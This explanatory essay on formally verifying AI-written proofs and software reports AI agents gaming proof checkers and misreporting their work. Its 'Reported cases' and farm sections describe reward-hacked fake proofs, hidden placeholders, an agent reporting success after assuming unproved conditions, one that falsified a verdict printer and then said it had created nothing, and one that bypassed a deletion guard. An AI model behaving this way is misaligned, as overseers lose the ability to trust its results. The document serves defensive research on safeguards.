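Suppose an agent keeps submitting proofs until one passes the checks. Each independent attempt has probability h of being a genuine proof and probability f of being a fake that passes by exploiting a flaw in the statement or the tools. The accepted proof is then a fake with probability f / (h + f). With h = 10% and f = 1%, this is about 9%. On a harder problem, where h is only 0.1% and f is unchanged, it is about 91%. If the theorem is false, h is zero and every proof that passes is a fake. An accepted proof is therefore most likely to exploit a flaw when a genuine proof is hardest to find. Training adds to this risk because rewarding fakes increases f.

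On the harder problem, a filter that catches nine in ten fake proofs would only reduce f to 0.1%, the same as h, so half of the accepted proofs would still be fake.

A training score can also punish fakes. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, used the score

s = Ω − A − 3P + 2V.

Here Ω is the weighted fraction of the required conditions that the verifier could prove. A is 1 if the agent changed the specification, P is 1 if it told the verifier to assume something it should have proved, and V is 1 if the whole program verifies and the agent did neither. Otherwise each is 0. Some typical scores are:

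- 3 for a complete, honest proof
- 0.6 for an honest attempt that proves 60% of the conditions
- 0 for a complete proof of an altered specification
- −1.5 for handing in nothing
- −2 for a "proof" that assumes the missing part.

An agent that gets stuck scores highest by submitting its unfinished proof. It can't raise Ω by setting itself easier conditions, because the original task fixes the conditions in advance. On held-out DafnyBench tasks that asked for both code and proof, training with this score raised the success rate from 66.1% to 93.5%, while a pass-or-fail reward reached 71.0%. That comparison mainly tests partial credit, so it doesn't show how much the penalties contributed.

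*SpecRL* describes a similar precaution for models that write specifications. Any trivially true specification scores zero, because it would verify easily and could otherwise outscore a meaningful attempt that fails.

### Reported cases

The clearest measurement comes from *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), which describes a theorem-proving model from the Chinese company Meituan. Around the 80th step of its training, the share of proofs that passed shot up. The reward program checked that Lean accepted the file and that the target theorem was unchanged, but the model could edit everything around the theorem. The developers wrote a stricter check that parses the file and looks for ways of cheating. They then went back to step 80 and resumed training with the repaired reward. Both versions of the model attempted the same 1,024 problems:

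| | Trained with the faulty reward | Trained with the repaired reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passed the old checks | 999 (97.6%) | 702 (68.6%) |
| Also passed the stricter check | 286 (27.9%) | 499 (48.7%) |

Of the first model's proofs that the old checks accepted, 71% were fakes by the stricter standard. The repaired reward reduced this to 29%, which is still high, though the second model had trained for only 16 steps since the repair. The second model also produced many more valid proofs, so the faulty reward had limited the ability the developers were trying to train.

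Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, listed the axioms behind every accepted proof from three small models. One of them, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, appeared to solve 13 of 659 university competition problems with 32 attempts at each, but four of these proofs depended on a hidden placeholder that the usual text search had missed. With 128 attempts, the model appeared to solve 18, but eight were fakes. The extra attempts added one genuine solution and four fakes. When the model used a more elaborate proof search, the audit cut its totals from 27 to 16 and from 44 to 25. The audit removed nothing from the other two models' results.

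A bug in Lean's front end, outside the kernel, kept the placeholders hidden. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) reports that at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug, which Lean's developers have since fixed. This qualifies Breitner's remark that he had not seen an agent exploit bugs in Lean unasked, since nobody asked this model to find one. But picking up a habit in training is different from deciding to attack the kernel, and an ordinary list of axioms exposed the habit.

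In Philipp's project to write verified security software, an agent couldn't prove some conditions about an encryption scheme, so it had the verifier assume them and reported success. A human reviewer noticed, and Philipp added a rule against such assumptions to the agent's instructions. The agent then began excluding code from verification in many places. Philipp couldn't ban all exclusions, because some code, such as the part that handles network connections, has to stay outside the proof.

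Sometimes the specification itself lets an agent avoid the intended work without tampering with anything. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a task whose specification included a helper function that computed the required answer. The model called the helper and earned the full reward. The verifier correctly accepted the program, but the model had not learned to write the algorithm.

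Nobody seems to have measured how often current agents game a proof checker. Older figures exist for research systems. Philipp cites one such system from 2025, AutoVerus, whose filters rejected 12% of its candidate proofs as unsafe. *Growing an Agent/Prover Interface* (2026) says that agents working in Rocq and Lean "sometimes try to cheat" the test program. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied cheating more generally in *CheatBench*, giving nine current agents difficult tasks with a planted opportunity to cheat, such as a file containing the answers. Overall cheating scores ranged from 11% to 78%. These rates don't carry over to proof checking, because the mathematics tasks tested whether an agent would open a planted proof, not whether it would try to game Lean. Telling the agents not to cheat often reduced cheating but didn't reliably prevent it, and that finding probably does carry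 over.

### Honest error and gaming

An agent that leaves a placeholder in the guard's proof may have forgotten it, or may have learned that proofs with placeholders are accepted. The file is the same in both cases and the theorem is unproved, so the supervisor can reject the proof without deciding which happened. Philipp says the data from his verification project, described below, are not enough to distinguish honest error from gaming, and he designed the project's safeguards to cover both.

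Safeguards have to be stronger against an agent that games the checks than against one that only makes honest mistakes. Honest mistakes are scattered, and many of them make a proof fail. Gaming concentrates on whatever the checks miss, so a gap that honest authors would hit once in a thousand proofs may appear in most of an agent's proofs after training. It is safer to design the safeguards for gaming and rely on the same checks to catch honest mistakes.

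An older version of the Lean Language Reference said comparator should be necessary only in high-risk cases, such as proof marketplaces and competitions with large rewards. The current version recommends it for all unreviewed AI-generated proofs.

### What each safeguard stops

Freezing the statement stops an agent from proving something easier. People review the statement, and after that the agent can't change it or any definition it depends on. In *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (2026), each problem refers to a fixed version of a specification file, with gaps for the agent's algorithm and proofs. The researchers review only the specification's physical model and its rules for counting the resources an algorithm uses. If they find a loophole, they revise the file themselves. The grader for *Vero*, the benchmark of verified software, copies only the passages an agent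 may edit into a fresh version of everything else.

Freezing can't repair a bad statement, such as the vacuous theorem about the guard over natural numbers.

Listing every axiom and placeholder stops an agent from assuming what it should prove. For Lean, the supervisor rejects anything beyond the three standard axioms. Searching for the word "sorry" isn't enough, as the DeepSeek proofs showed, because the assumption may not appear under that name. In Verus, assumptions are marked in the source code, and some are legitimate, so Strelbytska and colleagues reject any such mark that was not already in the task. The tool they started from checked only that the agent had added proof material and deleted nothing, so it would have accepted a proof that assumed its own conclusion.

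Lean's comparator combines these checks. The company writes a challenge file that contains the guard's rule `pay`, the theorem and a placeholder for the proof. The agent supplies a solution file with the same theorem and a real proof. According to Reservoir's *Comparator*, the tool's page in Lean's package index, it then works as follows:

1. It builds both files in a sandbox and exports the results as data.
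2. It checks that the theorem, and everything its statement uses, is the same in both files.
3. It checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms.
4. It passes the agent's exported proof to the kernel.

If the agent deleted the test from `pay`, step 2 fails, even though the line that states the theorem looks the same. If the agent left a placeholder in a lemma thousands of lines away, step 3 fails. The company must not have compiled the agent's file on that computer beforehand, because the file might have altered the challenge when it was compiled.

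Comparator is less help when the agent writes the guard as well as the proof. The agent then fills in the definition of `pay`, and comparator can check the definition's type and axioms but not whether it is a sensible guard. A guard that refuses every request would pass. According to Reservoir, such solutions must always be checked separately, possibly by a person.

Checking proofs with two tools of this kind can also reveal faults in the formal statements. *OEIS Open* (2026) used an older tool, SafeVerify, to judge Claude Opus 4.8's attempts at 492 conjectures about number sequences, then repeated the check with comparator. For five conjectures, comparator rejected proofs that SafeVerify had accepted, and all five had defective formal statements. Comparator also accepted two proofs on which SafeVerify had run out of time or memory.

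An agent may edit a test, alter its copy of the library, or report a success that never happened. Rerunning all the checks from a clean state stops it from benefiting from this. In *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which tests agents on open problems, only the Lean source of a submission leaves the agent's environment. The organisers compile it elsewhere with their own tools, so tampering with the agent's copy of Lean has no effect on the result. The proof's author should not be the one to rerun the checks, because an author who has misunderstood the task will probably repeat the misunderstanding.

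A published list of what must still be trusted shows readers where an undiscovered fault could make an accepted proof worthless. *FrontierMath Erdős* lists only Lean's kernel, comparator and the sandbox. The list doesn't block anything by itself, but a program can compare a proof's assumptions against it and detect any that an agent has added.

### The zero-trust farm

Philipp's *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* describes a project, which Philipp calls a farm, that uses all of these safeguards. "Zero trust" comes from network security, where it means that no component is trusted merely because it is inside the system. The farm produces the verified certificate checkers for solvers described earlier, and the AI agents that build them are as untrusted as the solvers.

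A person decides what to build and reviews each specification. Agents, almost all of them running Claude Opus 5.5, do everything else, and nobody reads their code or proofs. They divide the work like this:

- Some agents write a specification in Isabelle, a proof that a checker meeting it is sound, and a slow reference checker that Isabelle generates from the definitions.
- Separate agents write a fast checker in Rust and verify it with Verus, against a line-by-line copy of the Isabelle specification.
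- Reviewing agents look for counterexamples to the specification before it is frozen.
- An integrating agent rebuilds the work from scratch, reruns every check and often adds a counterexample of its own.

Once a specification is frozen, a program blocks the implementing agents from changing it. An agent that finds the specification unworkable can report the conflict, with evidence, but can't settle it. Every product comes with a trust manifest that lists each assumption, skipped proof and unverified component, with a reason. A "hygiene tool" compares the assumptions and skipped proofs in the code with those in the manifest and fails if they differ.

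The design is circular because Verus, which verified the fast checkers, relies on the solver z3, one of the programs the farm was supposed to remove the need to trust. The agents therefore modified z3 to emit a certificate with each answer. Verifying the three checkers and 17 example programs took 3,726 solver queries. Two separately written checkers accepted the certificates for 3,710 of them, and a third method, for arithmetic on binary numbers, covered the other 16.

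A certified query may still be the wrong one, as with the translation error in the guard. A second program, the validator, recomputes each query from Verus's intermediate version of the code and compares it with what z3 received. All 3,726 queries passed this test too. Certification and validation together took about 22 minutes, roughly as long as Verus's own run.

The result is strong for the programs it covers, but none of the examples came from outside. Philipp wrote some for a tutorial, and an agent wrote the others while preparing the certificate format. The farm also still depends on Verus correctly translating Rust into the intermediate version.

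The validator needs a definition of what that intermediate version means. The agents wrote one in Isabelle, and it failed four of its six independent reviews before the freeze, even though the validator reported full success in every round. Reviewers found that the definition admitted false axioms and sometimes confused one name with another. In the fourth round, a reviewer showed that two trusted programs could read the same text differently, so that a spurious query was both validated and certified. The agents repaired this and kept the example as a permanent test. They also compared how the two programs read two million random or altered inputs and found no further disagreement.

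A similar thing happened with the program that reads queries about binary numbers. The agents' tests all passed, but when a reviewer planted 18 errors in the program, the tests missed 15 of them, including three that could make a false result look certified. It took 101 new tests to catch them all. In both cases the agents had produced plausible evidence for incorrect work, and only a separate reviewer's counterexample exposed it. That reviewer was usually another copy of the same model working in a separate session, and Philipp warns that such reviewers may share the author's blind spots.

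### Defects planted to test the farm

Philipp then tested the farm by attacking it. Agents instructed to deceive the integration checks mostly refused or stopped, because of their safety training. One had already changed the function that prints the verdict, and its final report said that it had created nothing. Philipp switched to a fixed catalogue of planted defects:

| Kind of defect | Planted | Accepted at first | Accepted after repairs |
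| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False certificate for a formula that has a solution | 5 | 0 | No repair needed |
| Fault in the translation into solver queries | 39 | 0 | No repair needed |
| Change to a frozen specification | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Hidden assumption or skipped proof | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Test that can't fail | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| False verdict printed by trusted output code | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The verified checkers and the validator stopped all 44 defects aimed at them. The tools that guard the process let through 14 of 17.

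Philipp traced the failures to six gaps. In three, a guard existed but checked for familiar signs of trouble instead of checking what the compiler would read or what a command would do. The other three had no effective guard. For example, the validator had withstood every attack, but no rule required anyone to run it, and one of the three checkers had never been run through it.

Philipp considers the false verdicts the most serious. A checker can have a correct soundness proof and still print a success message for a certificate it has rejected, because the proof does not cover the function that prints the message. The first repair froze the contents of these printing functions, but two further variants of the problem got past it. The farm now freezes the entire files that contain the functions.

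The zeros in the last column are weaker evidence than they look, because Philipp designed the repairs for this catalogue and then tested them on it. The matrix programs that Fountoulakis and colleagues audited had also passed every test they were built to pass. An attack that nobody has thought of could still succeed.

The specification for one checker requires only that if the checker accepts a certificate, the formula has no solution. A checker that secretly rejected some valid certificates would therefore satisfy the specification and pass every mechanical check. Philipp didn't build such a checker, because the wording of the theorem is enough to show this. Only a person or agent who reviews the specification can notice the missing requirement.

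### Whether ordinary code can guard a proof

One objection is that these safeguards only replace the company's trust in the agent's proof with trust in comparator, a sandbox, some scripts and perhaps a hygiene tool, none of which comes with its own proof. In the farm, agents even wrote the guards. The 14 accepted defects support the objection, and so does a known weakness in comparator's sandbox. Comparator's instructions currently include an extra layer of protection to work around that weakness.

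The farm also produced an unplanned example, in which an agent went around a safeguard with no intention of cheating. A guard blocked the agent in charge from deleting a leftover from one of the attacks. The agent had a legitimate reason to tidy up, so it tried a different command that the guard didn't cover. A separate permission system stopped it.

The usual reply is that the guards are small. The farm's process tools come to 1,357 lines, compared with about 132,000 lines of agent-written Isabelle and Rust. The first figure understates a little what must be trusted, because it leaves out the specifications, input readers and output code. Including them brings the total to about 14,900 lines, not counting compilers and kernels. That is still only about a ninth of the agent-written amount, and a reviewer can concentrate on it.

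Verifying the guards would help in some places. The agents proved part of the path from a checker's decision to its printed verdict, and Verus then rejected all 23 faults planted there. But the claim that no agent can alter a given file by any means is about the whole operating system, which is far harder to specify than a certificate checker.

Putting the guards where the agents can't change them would probably help more. In the farm, the guards run under the same user account as the agents, so an agent that found an unguarded way to write files could also change the manifest meant to expose it. Philipp leaves this separation to future work. A company with one small theorem to protect can already separate them by keeping the challenge file on a computer the agent can't write to, accepting only source text from the agent, and running comparator on that computer. The company would still depend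 on ordinary code, but the agent could reach that code only through the file it submits.

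## From a proved property to a safe system

Suppose the company keeps its challenge file where the agent can't reach it, and comparator accepts the agent's proof that the purchasing guard's balance never goes negative. The company still has to decide whether the guard is safe to use. Getting from "proved" to "safe" takes four premises:

1. The property rules out the harm that matters.
2. The model in the theorem matches the real system and its surroundings.
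3. The system in use is the one the theorem describes.
4. The proof is valid.

If all four are true, the harm can't happen. But the agent may spend the budget on illegal goods, which the property allows. Two copies of the guard may read the same balance at the same moment, which the model leaves out. Or somebody may install an old version of the guard that the theorem doesn't cover.

Harm requires at least one false premise, so if qᵢ is the chance that premise i is false,

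P(harm) ≤ q₁ + q₂ + q₃ + q₄.

Suppose the proof has a one-in-a-million chance of being invalid and each of the other three premises has a 2% chance of being false. The bound is then just over 6%, and a perfect proof checker would only lower it to 6%. Better kernels reduce only q₄, the chance that the proof is invalid, while most of the doubt is about the property, the model and the system in use.

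### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

Anthropic and Theorem's work on 123 open-source libraries shows how these premises apply to ordinary software. The project started from fuzz tests, which are short programs that pass a string of bytes to a library, for example by having an image library open the bytes as a picture. A fuzzer runs the test on millions of random inputs and reports any that cause a crash. All 123 libraries already had such tests because they belong to OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzzing open-source software.

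As OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) explains, the researchers had each test converted automatically into a formal statement, which Claude then proved. In outline, the statement is

for every input s smaller than 64 megabytes, the compiled test, when run on s, exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion.

The number of possible inputs of this size has more than 150 million digits. A fuzzer can try only a tiny fraction of them, whereas the theorem covers them all.

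The project proved 239 of these statements, about two per library, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs cover programs compiled for RISC-V, a family of processors with a fairly simple instruction set. A program of 18,000 instructions took about 600,000 of the project's 180 million lines of Rocq, or about 33 lines per instruction.

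This method avoids much of the work of writing specifications. Whoever wrote the fuzz test had already chosen which functions to call and how to call them, and "it must not crash" means the same for every library. But the theorem covers only the functions and settings that the test uses. If a test opens pictures but never saves them, the theorem doesn't cover saving. If the test always uses the default settings, a user who changes one has no guarantee.

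Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One bug in libexpat, a library for reading XML files, let certain inputs overflow a buffer. Anthropic reports that some of the bugs had gone undetected for years. The bugs are evidence that the formal statements were not vacuous, because Claude could have proved a vacuous statement about the faulty code too.

If a fuzz test could crash one release of a library, a theorem that no input crashes the library must be about a repaired version. Anyone still running the old release has the bug, and the proof doesn't cover their copy, even if the library is widely reported to be "verified".

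### Harms that don't crash a program

A program can do serious damage without crashing. When the purchasing guard accepts a request for −50, it exits normally with no memory error. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes logic bugs, which break the unwritten rules of how software should work but rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. The researchers tested four ways of using language models to find them, and the simplest worked best.

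A no-crash theorem therefore covers one class of harm. That class is important because attackers often use memory errors to take over a computer. But a password-checking library could satisfy the theorem while accepting every password.

Stronger theorems need a description of correct behaviour. The same project proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib conforms to RFC 1950, the published standard for the zlib format. Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved in Verus that it follows a formal description of CPython, Python's standard implementation. The proof doesn't show that the description itself is right, so the researchers ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs through both the interpreter and CPython. The results matched in 99.95% of cases, and the remaining 850 or so were known edge cases.

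These projects had an existing standard or a working program to compare with. Most companies' rules about what their software should do are scattered through contracts, old emails and employees' memories. Claude can help write those rules down, but someone at the company has to confirm them.

### A model of the processor and the operating system

A theorem about compiled code needs a model of the computer that runs it. The 123-library proofs assume models of a RISC-V processor and Linux. According to OpenNET, they don't cover problems with threads (parts of a program that run at the same time), dynamic linking or faulty hardware. With dynamic linking, a program loads shared code from the user's computer when it starts, so some of the code that runs may differ between computers.

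*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) quotes Anthropic and Theorem as saying that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and link them dynamically to glibc, the usual C library on Linux. The proofs are about RISC-V programs that had musl, a smaller C library, linked into them in advance. So the theorem doesn't cover the bytes that most users run. The proofs still make faults in the shared source code less likely, but they can't rule out a fault that appears only when the same code is compiled for x86.

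Leip works at Zellic, a security company that has been closing this gap since mid-September 2026 with its partner V12. Their Lean theorem covers a run of an x86 program with glibc built in, from the moment Linux starts it until it exits. This is much harder than working with musl on RISC-V. A plain C program with glibc on x86 tends to execute about ten times as many distinct instructions before it reaches the programmer's own code. The function that compares two strings has 14 instructions in musl's RISC-V version, while the version glibc selects for Zellic's processor has 316, with 45 jumps.

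The theorem assumes that the processor is the model in Zellic's test machine, that Linux never refuses the program's requests for memory, that the program has only one thread, and that nothing outside interferes with it. The theorem allows the program to get stuck or crash while glibc is starting up, but restricts what it can do before then. A user can check some of these assumptions directly, such as the processor model. Ruling out interference is harder, since another program with enough privileges could alter the verified program's memory.

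Proofs about compiled bytes don't require trust in the compiler. At the other extreme, some theorems are about a model that an AI wrote after reading the code. In one case that Tolmach and Klaus discuss, Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, asked Claude Opus 5.5 to formalise one of Anthropic's software kits in Lean. A couple of short prompts produced 16 sets of proposed changes that fixed bugs and race conditions (faults that depend on which of two operations happens first). Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real and call this an excellent way to find them, but argue that it doesn't yet show whether the code is correct.

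A model can differ from the code it represents. An engineer can check a bug found in the model by trying to reproduce it in the code, so a mistake in the model wastes only some effort. But if the model has no bugs, there is nothing to reproduce, and the code may still contain a fault that the AI left out of the model. A supervisor can reduce this risk by running the model and the code on the same inputs and comparing the results, as the researchers did with Python. Tolmach and Klaus also suggest using formal models as references for fuzzing.

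### Two faults outside lean-zip's proofs

Lean-zip is the zlib rewrite in Lean to which Claude added a gigabyte limit. Its main theorem, decompress(compress(d)) = d, covers only files that lean-zip has compressed. An attacker can send the decompressor a file that `compress` would never produce, and this theorem doesn't restrict what happens then. Two functions that returned their input unchanged would also satisfy it. Lean-zip has other theorems, including some about the compression format.

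kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attack on lean-zip by a Claude agent. The experimenter first removed the theorems and documentation, in case the agent gave up early on learning that the code was verified. The agent then ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, or nearly 106 million runs, and wrote 48 hostile files by hand. It found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but it did find two faults outside the proofs.

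One bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives. The header of a ZIP file gives the size of its compressed contents, and lean-zip used this number without checking it against the size of the file. An attacker could send a 156-byte file whose header gave a size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes), and lean-zip would run out of memory and crash. Nobody had proved anything about the archive reader, although it was part of the system in use.

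The other fault was in the way Lean's runtime sets aside memory. To store n bytes, the runtime asked for 24 + n, because each array needs 24 bytes of bookkeeping. But a 64-bit processor stores sums only up to 2⁶⁴ − 1 and then starts again from 0. For n = 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum came out as

24 + 2⁶⁴ − 1 − 2⁶⁴ = 23.

The runtime therefore set aside 23 bytes and copied the whole file into them, overwriting whatever came next in memory. The fault affected every version of Lean 4 up to at least April 2026, when the experimenter reported it. The theorem models an array as a mathematical list that, unlike a real array, takes up no memory, so the proofs can't reveal a fault in how the runtime allocates memory for it.

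This is still a good result for verification. Programs that unpack files have a long history of memory errors, and a capable attacker found none in the verified part. kirancodes.me compares the result to a study of CompCert, a verified C compiler, in which testers found no bugs in the verified optimisation passes but found some in the unverified front end.

It also shows where to spend testing effort. Defending Cryspen's cryptographic libraries, Bhargavan argues that proofs can remove whole classes of bugs from large parts of a program, so testers can concentrate on the rest. That only works if people know which parts are verified. Symbolic Software published five new vulnerabilities in Cryspen's libraries on 5 February, according to its *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026). A week later Bhargavan wrote that Cryspen had begun revising its documentation to show more clearly what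 its proofs cover, information that would have helped users before anyone found a bug.

### Guaranteed safe AI

A library has a precise description, and so does the format of the files it reads. An AI system that drives a car or designs a drug acts on a world without one. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed a framework for extending proofs to such systems. It has three components:

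- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world
- a safety specification, which describes mathematically which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which provides evidence that anyone can audit that the AI system meets the specification in the world model.

These correspond to the premises about the model, the property and the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues use "safety" more broadly than formal methods researchers do, to mean whatever requirements matter most. They also allow guarantees weaker than a proof. The verifier may show that the chance of breaking the specification is below some limit, or only estimate that limit, provided the estimate converges with more computing time. Ideally, society decides together how much risk is acceptable.

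The case for the framework rests on the limits of testing. Evaluators examined ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users found ways around its safety precautions within a day. Test results can also become unreliable when conditions change. If a self-driving car covers a million miles safely, and people then learn to drive more aggressively around such cars because they always give way, the record no longer predicts much. A proof has a similar weakness, because a world model that assumed ordinary drivers would become outdated at the same time.

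Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, to err on the side of allowing too much. Write R for the set of things that can really happen, W for those that the world model allows, and A for those that the specification allows. If

R ⊆ W and W ⊆ A,

then R ⊆ A, and the system is safe in the sense of the specification. The verifier proves W ⊆ A. The world model doesn't have to predict what will happen, as long as it leaves out nothing that can.

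Suppose a delivery cart must never hit a stationary obstacle, and its sensor detects obstacles up to 3 metres ahead. A cart moving at speed v that brakes with deceleration a travels v²/(2a) before stopping. At 2 metres per second on a dry floor, where a is at least 2 metres per second squared, it stops within 2²/(2 × 2) = 1 metre. On a wet floor, a might be only 0.5, and the cart would need 4 metres, which is more than the sensor's range. A proof that assumes a dry floor would still be valid, but it wouldn't show that the cart is safe on a wet one.

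If the model allows any deceleration of 0.5 or more, the theorem holds on both floors, but the cart has to slow down to about 1.7 metres per second. If the model also allows for spilled oil, where deceleration might be almost 0, the only provably safe cart is one that doesn't move. A more cautious model makes the premise about the real world easier to believe but the system less useful.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), where Dalrymple worked when the framework appeared, turned the idea into Safeguarded AI, a £59 million funding programme that began in 2024. Under the original plan, AI systems would help experts build world models and specifications for particular fields, such as electricity grids. The AI systems would then produce controllers with proofs attached, and a "gatekeeper" would check each proof before letting a controller act.

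### Omohundro's proposal and Dickson's objections

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who also co-wrote the framework, had gone further in 2023, arguing that provable safety is the only path to controlling AI systems more capable than people. Omohundro has since said that he focuses on the infrastructure around AI. He wants software without security holes, hardware that doesn't leak secrets and cryptography that no mathematical attack can break. Provably secure hardware could limit how much computing power an AI gets and whether it can copy itself.

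The AI does not have to be trusted. It would submit a design or an action with a proof that the submission meets the stated requirements, and a trusted system would check the proof before using the design or taking the action. This extends Necula and Lee's scheme for packet filters to drugs, chips and power stations.

Andrew Dickson, a critic of the proposal, objects that such a proof can at best be about a rough approximation of what a machine will do, because physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules. Omohundro replies that the known laws of particle physics and gravity cover everything in ordinary experience. He adds that engineers already have formal models and design rules for their own fields, and researchers are starting to write such models in Lean.

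The reply about fundamental laws is weak, because knowing the laws doesn't mean anyone can compute what follows from them. Other critics point out that nobody has used particle physics to derive how water freezes without also using observations of water as a guide. Engineers use different approximations for glass fibre, friction and flowing air, take many of their numbers from experiments, and overbuild to allow for what they can't calculate.

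Omohundro's better argument draws on engineers' design rules. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, according to Dalrymple and colleagues, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. Bridge builders achieved this without a complete physics of steel. They used simple models with wide margins, and this overbuilding works in the same way as a cautious world model. They also chose designs they could analyse. Omohundro likewise wants to design systems that people can verify, rather than try to verify existing ones.

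Even so, it is easier to prove safety for a bridge than for a biological design. A bridge has a few ways to fail, and engineers have learned them from thousands of bridges. Suppose an AI submits a new DNA sequence with a proof that it is harmless. The proof needs a model of everything the sequence might do inside a human body, and nobody has one. A cautious model would have to allow for almost any effect, which would rule out nearly every useful sequence.

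Dickson's other objection is that harm is hard to specify. We can prove that a program that handles untrusted files never overflows a buffer, but it is unclear how to state that it never harms another system on the internet. One critic describes a series of innocent-looking requests that triggers an unknown bug in somebody else's database. To rule this out, the specification would have to describe every other system and everything that could go wrong with it. A rule that the program must never affect anything outside itself is easy to state, but it would make the program useless.

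Dalrymple and colleagues agree that harm and causation are hard to define in general. They answer that theoretical definitions exist, that people can sometimes define harm for a particular setting, and that a system can be required to meet several specifications in case one is wrong. Defining harm for a particular setting works well for the delivery cart, where "never hit a stationary obstacle" covers most of what people fear. It works less well for a general-purpose assistant that answers chemistry questions, writes software and gives divorce advice, because no list of settings is complete.

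Using several specifications helps if they fail in different cases. If one forbids spending above the budget and another forbids buying from unapproved suppliers, together they catch more misuse than either alone. Neither prevents an agent from overpaying an approved supplier within budget, and a third rule would prevent this only if somebody thought to add it.

Another objection is that an AI system might act outside the protected infrastructure. Omohundro concedes that this could be a huge problem. He envisions a future in which all AI systems run on a single infrastructure with proved safety properties, and he expects the period before then to be the most dangerous.

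Omohundro also predicted in 2024 that AI systems would prove theorems as well as people with doctorates by 2026, and that many applications to safety would follow. The first prediction came true. Safety has since progressed mostly in software, where people already had good models. Dickson's objections were about the models, so making proofs easier to produce doesn't resolve them.

### What people can prove about neural networks

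Omohundro's approach treats the AI as a black box. Other researchers try to prove something about the neural network itself, and the most common theorem is local robustness. Take a photograph x that a network correctly labels "stop sign", and let every pixel change by at most ε. The network is locally robust at x if

for every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i, label(x′) = label(x).

One way to prove this is to track the range of values that each unit can take. Suppose a tiny network has two inputs, both equal to 1, and answers "stop sign" when the score 1 − 2·ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is positive. If each input can change by up to 0.1, then x₁ − x₂ is between −0.2 and 0.2, so the ReLU outputs between 0 and 0.2 and the score is between 0.6 and 1. The score is always positive, so the network is robust for ε = 0.1. If each input can change by up to 0.3, the score falls to −0.2 at x₁ = 1.3 and x₂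 = 0.7, so the network is not robust for ε = 0.3.

In a larger network the ranges soon become too wide to be useful, and the verifier has to split the problem into cases, as with the function ReLU(x) − x earlier. Isac and colleagues produced proofs for networks with up to a few hundred ReLUs. Verifiers that don't emit proofs can handle image classifiers with millions of parameters, but the user has to trust the verifier, and these classifiers are still far smaller than the largest language models.

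Besides size, another difficulty is that local robustness covers only small changes to the pixels of one photograph. A sticker on the sign changes a few pixels a great deal, and photographing it from the other side of the road changes nearly all of them, so the theorem covers neither. Robustness is popular partly because it's easy to state, whereas nobody knows how to specify in terms of pixels the set of all pictures that contain a stop sign.

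A theorem about accuracy covers more inputs. Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, who later worked on the 123-library project, had earlier worked with colleagues on very small transformers, the type of network behind language models. They trained the networks to pick the largest number from a short list, and proved lower limits on how often the networks were right. One way to prove such a limit is to run the network on every list. With 64 possible numbers and four in each list, that takes

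64⁴ ≈ 16.8 million

runs, which is easy for a computer. A language model with 50,000 possible tokens has about 10⁴⁷ possible prompts of only ten tokens, so checking each one is out of the question.

A shorter proof has to use some knowledge of how the network works. These networks gave more weight to larger numbers and copied the number with the most weight. A proof that uses this fact can cover many lists at once by showing that the gap in weight between the largest number and the others is big enough. A more faithful account of how the network worked gave tighter bounds on its accuracy. But small irregularities in the network's parameters add up, and a short proof has to assume the worst about each. This was a serious problem even for a single-layer network.

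The task "pick the largest number" has an exact definition, which makes it convenient to prove things about. People who worry about language models want to know whether the models are honest, or whether they would help to hide a crime. Even a complete understanding of a model's parameters wouldn't give us an exact definition of honesty.

### Safety research without a clear test of success

Some AI companies hope to have AI agents do much of the research on making later AI systems safe. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute explain why most of that research wouldn't lend itself to formal proof, even if the agents are very good at writing proofs.

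They distinguish between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A crisp task, such as proving a mathematical result or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria for success. In a fuzzy task, it's harder to specify what counts as a good answer, and reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus. They worry about fuzzy tasks where human judgement is also systematically wrong, because training an agent on people's approval then teaches it to make the mistakes that people miss.

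One proposed plan is for each generation of agents to help estimate the probability that the next one is scheming, meaning that it covertly pursues a hidden goal. Researchers can't safely measure this directly, because they would have to give a dangerous system the chance to do real harm and watch what it does. They have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests, and judge how much the results reveal.

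Assessors also have to combine test results that may share a flaw. An assessment that treats the tests as independent may badly understate the risk even if every test result is correct, as with proof checkers that share a bug. In most sciences, later work would expose the error, but here the company may have released the system by then.

A formal statement can still cover some parts of such an assessment:

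| Part of the assessment | What a theorem could establish | What people would still have to judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Containment | The agent can't write outside its own directory, in a given model of the operating system | Whether it could do harm in some other way |
| Monitoring | No command runs before the monitor has approved it | Whether the monitor recognises a harmful command |
| Experiments | The program computes the stated measure for every set of results | Whether the measure reveals anything about honesty |
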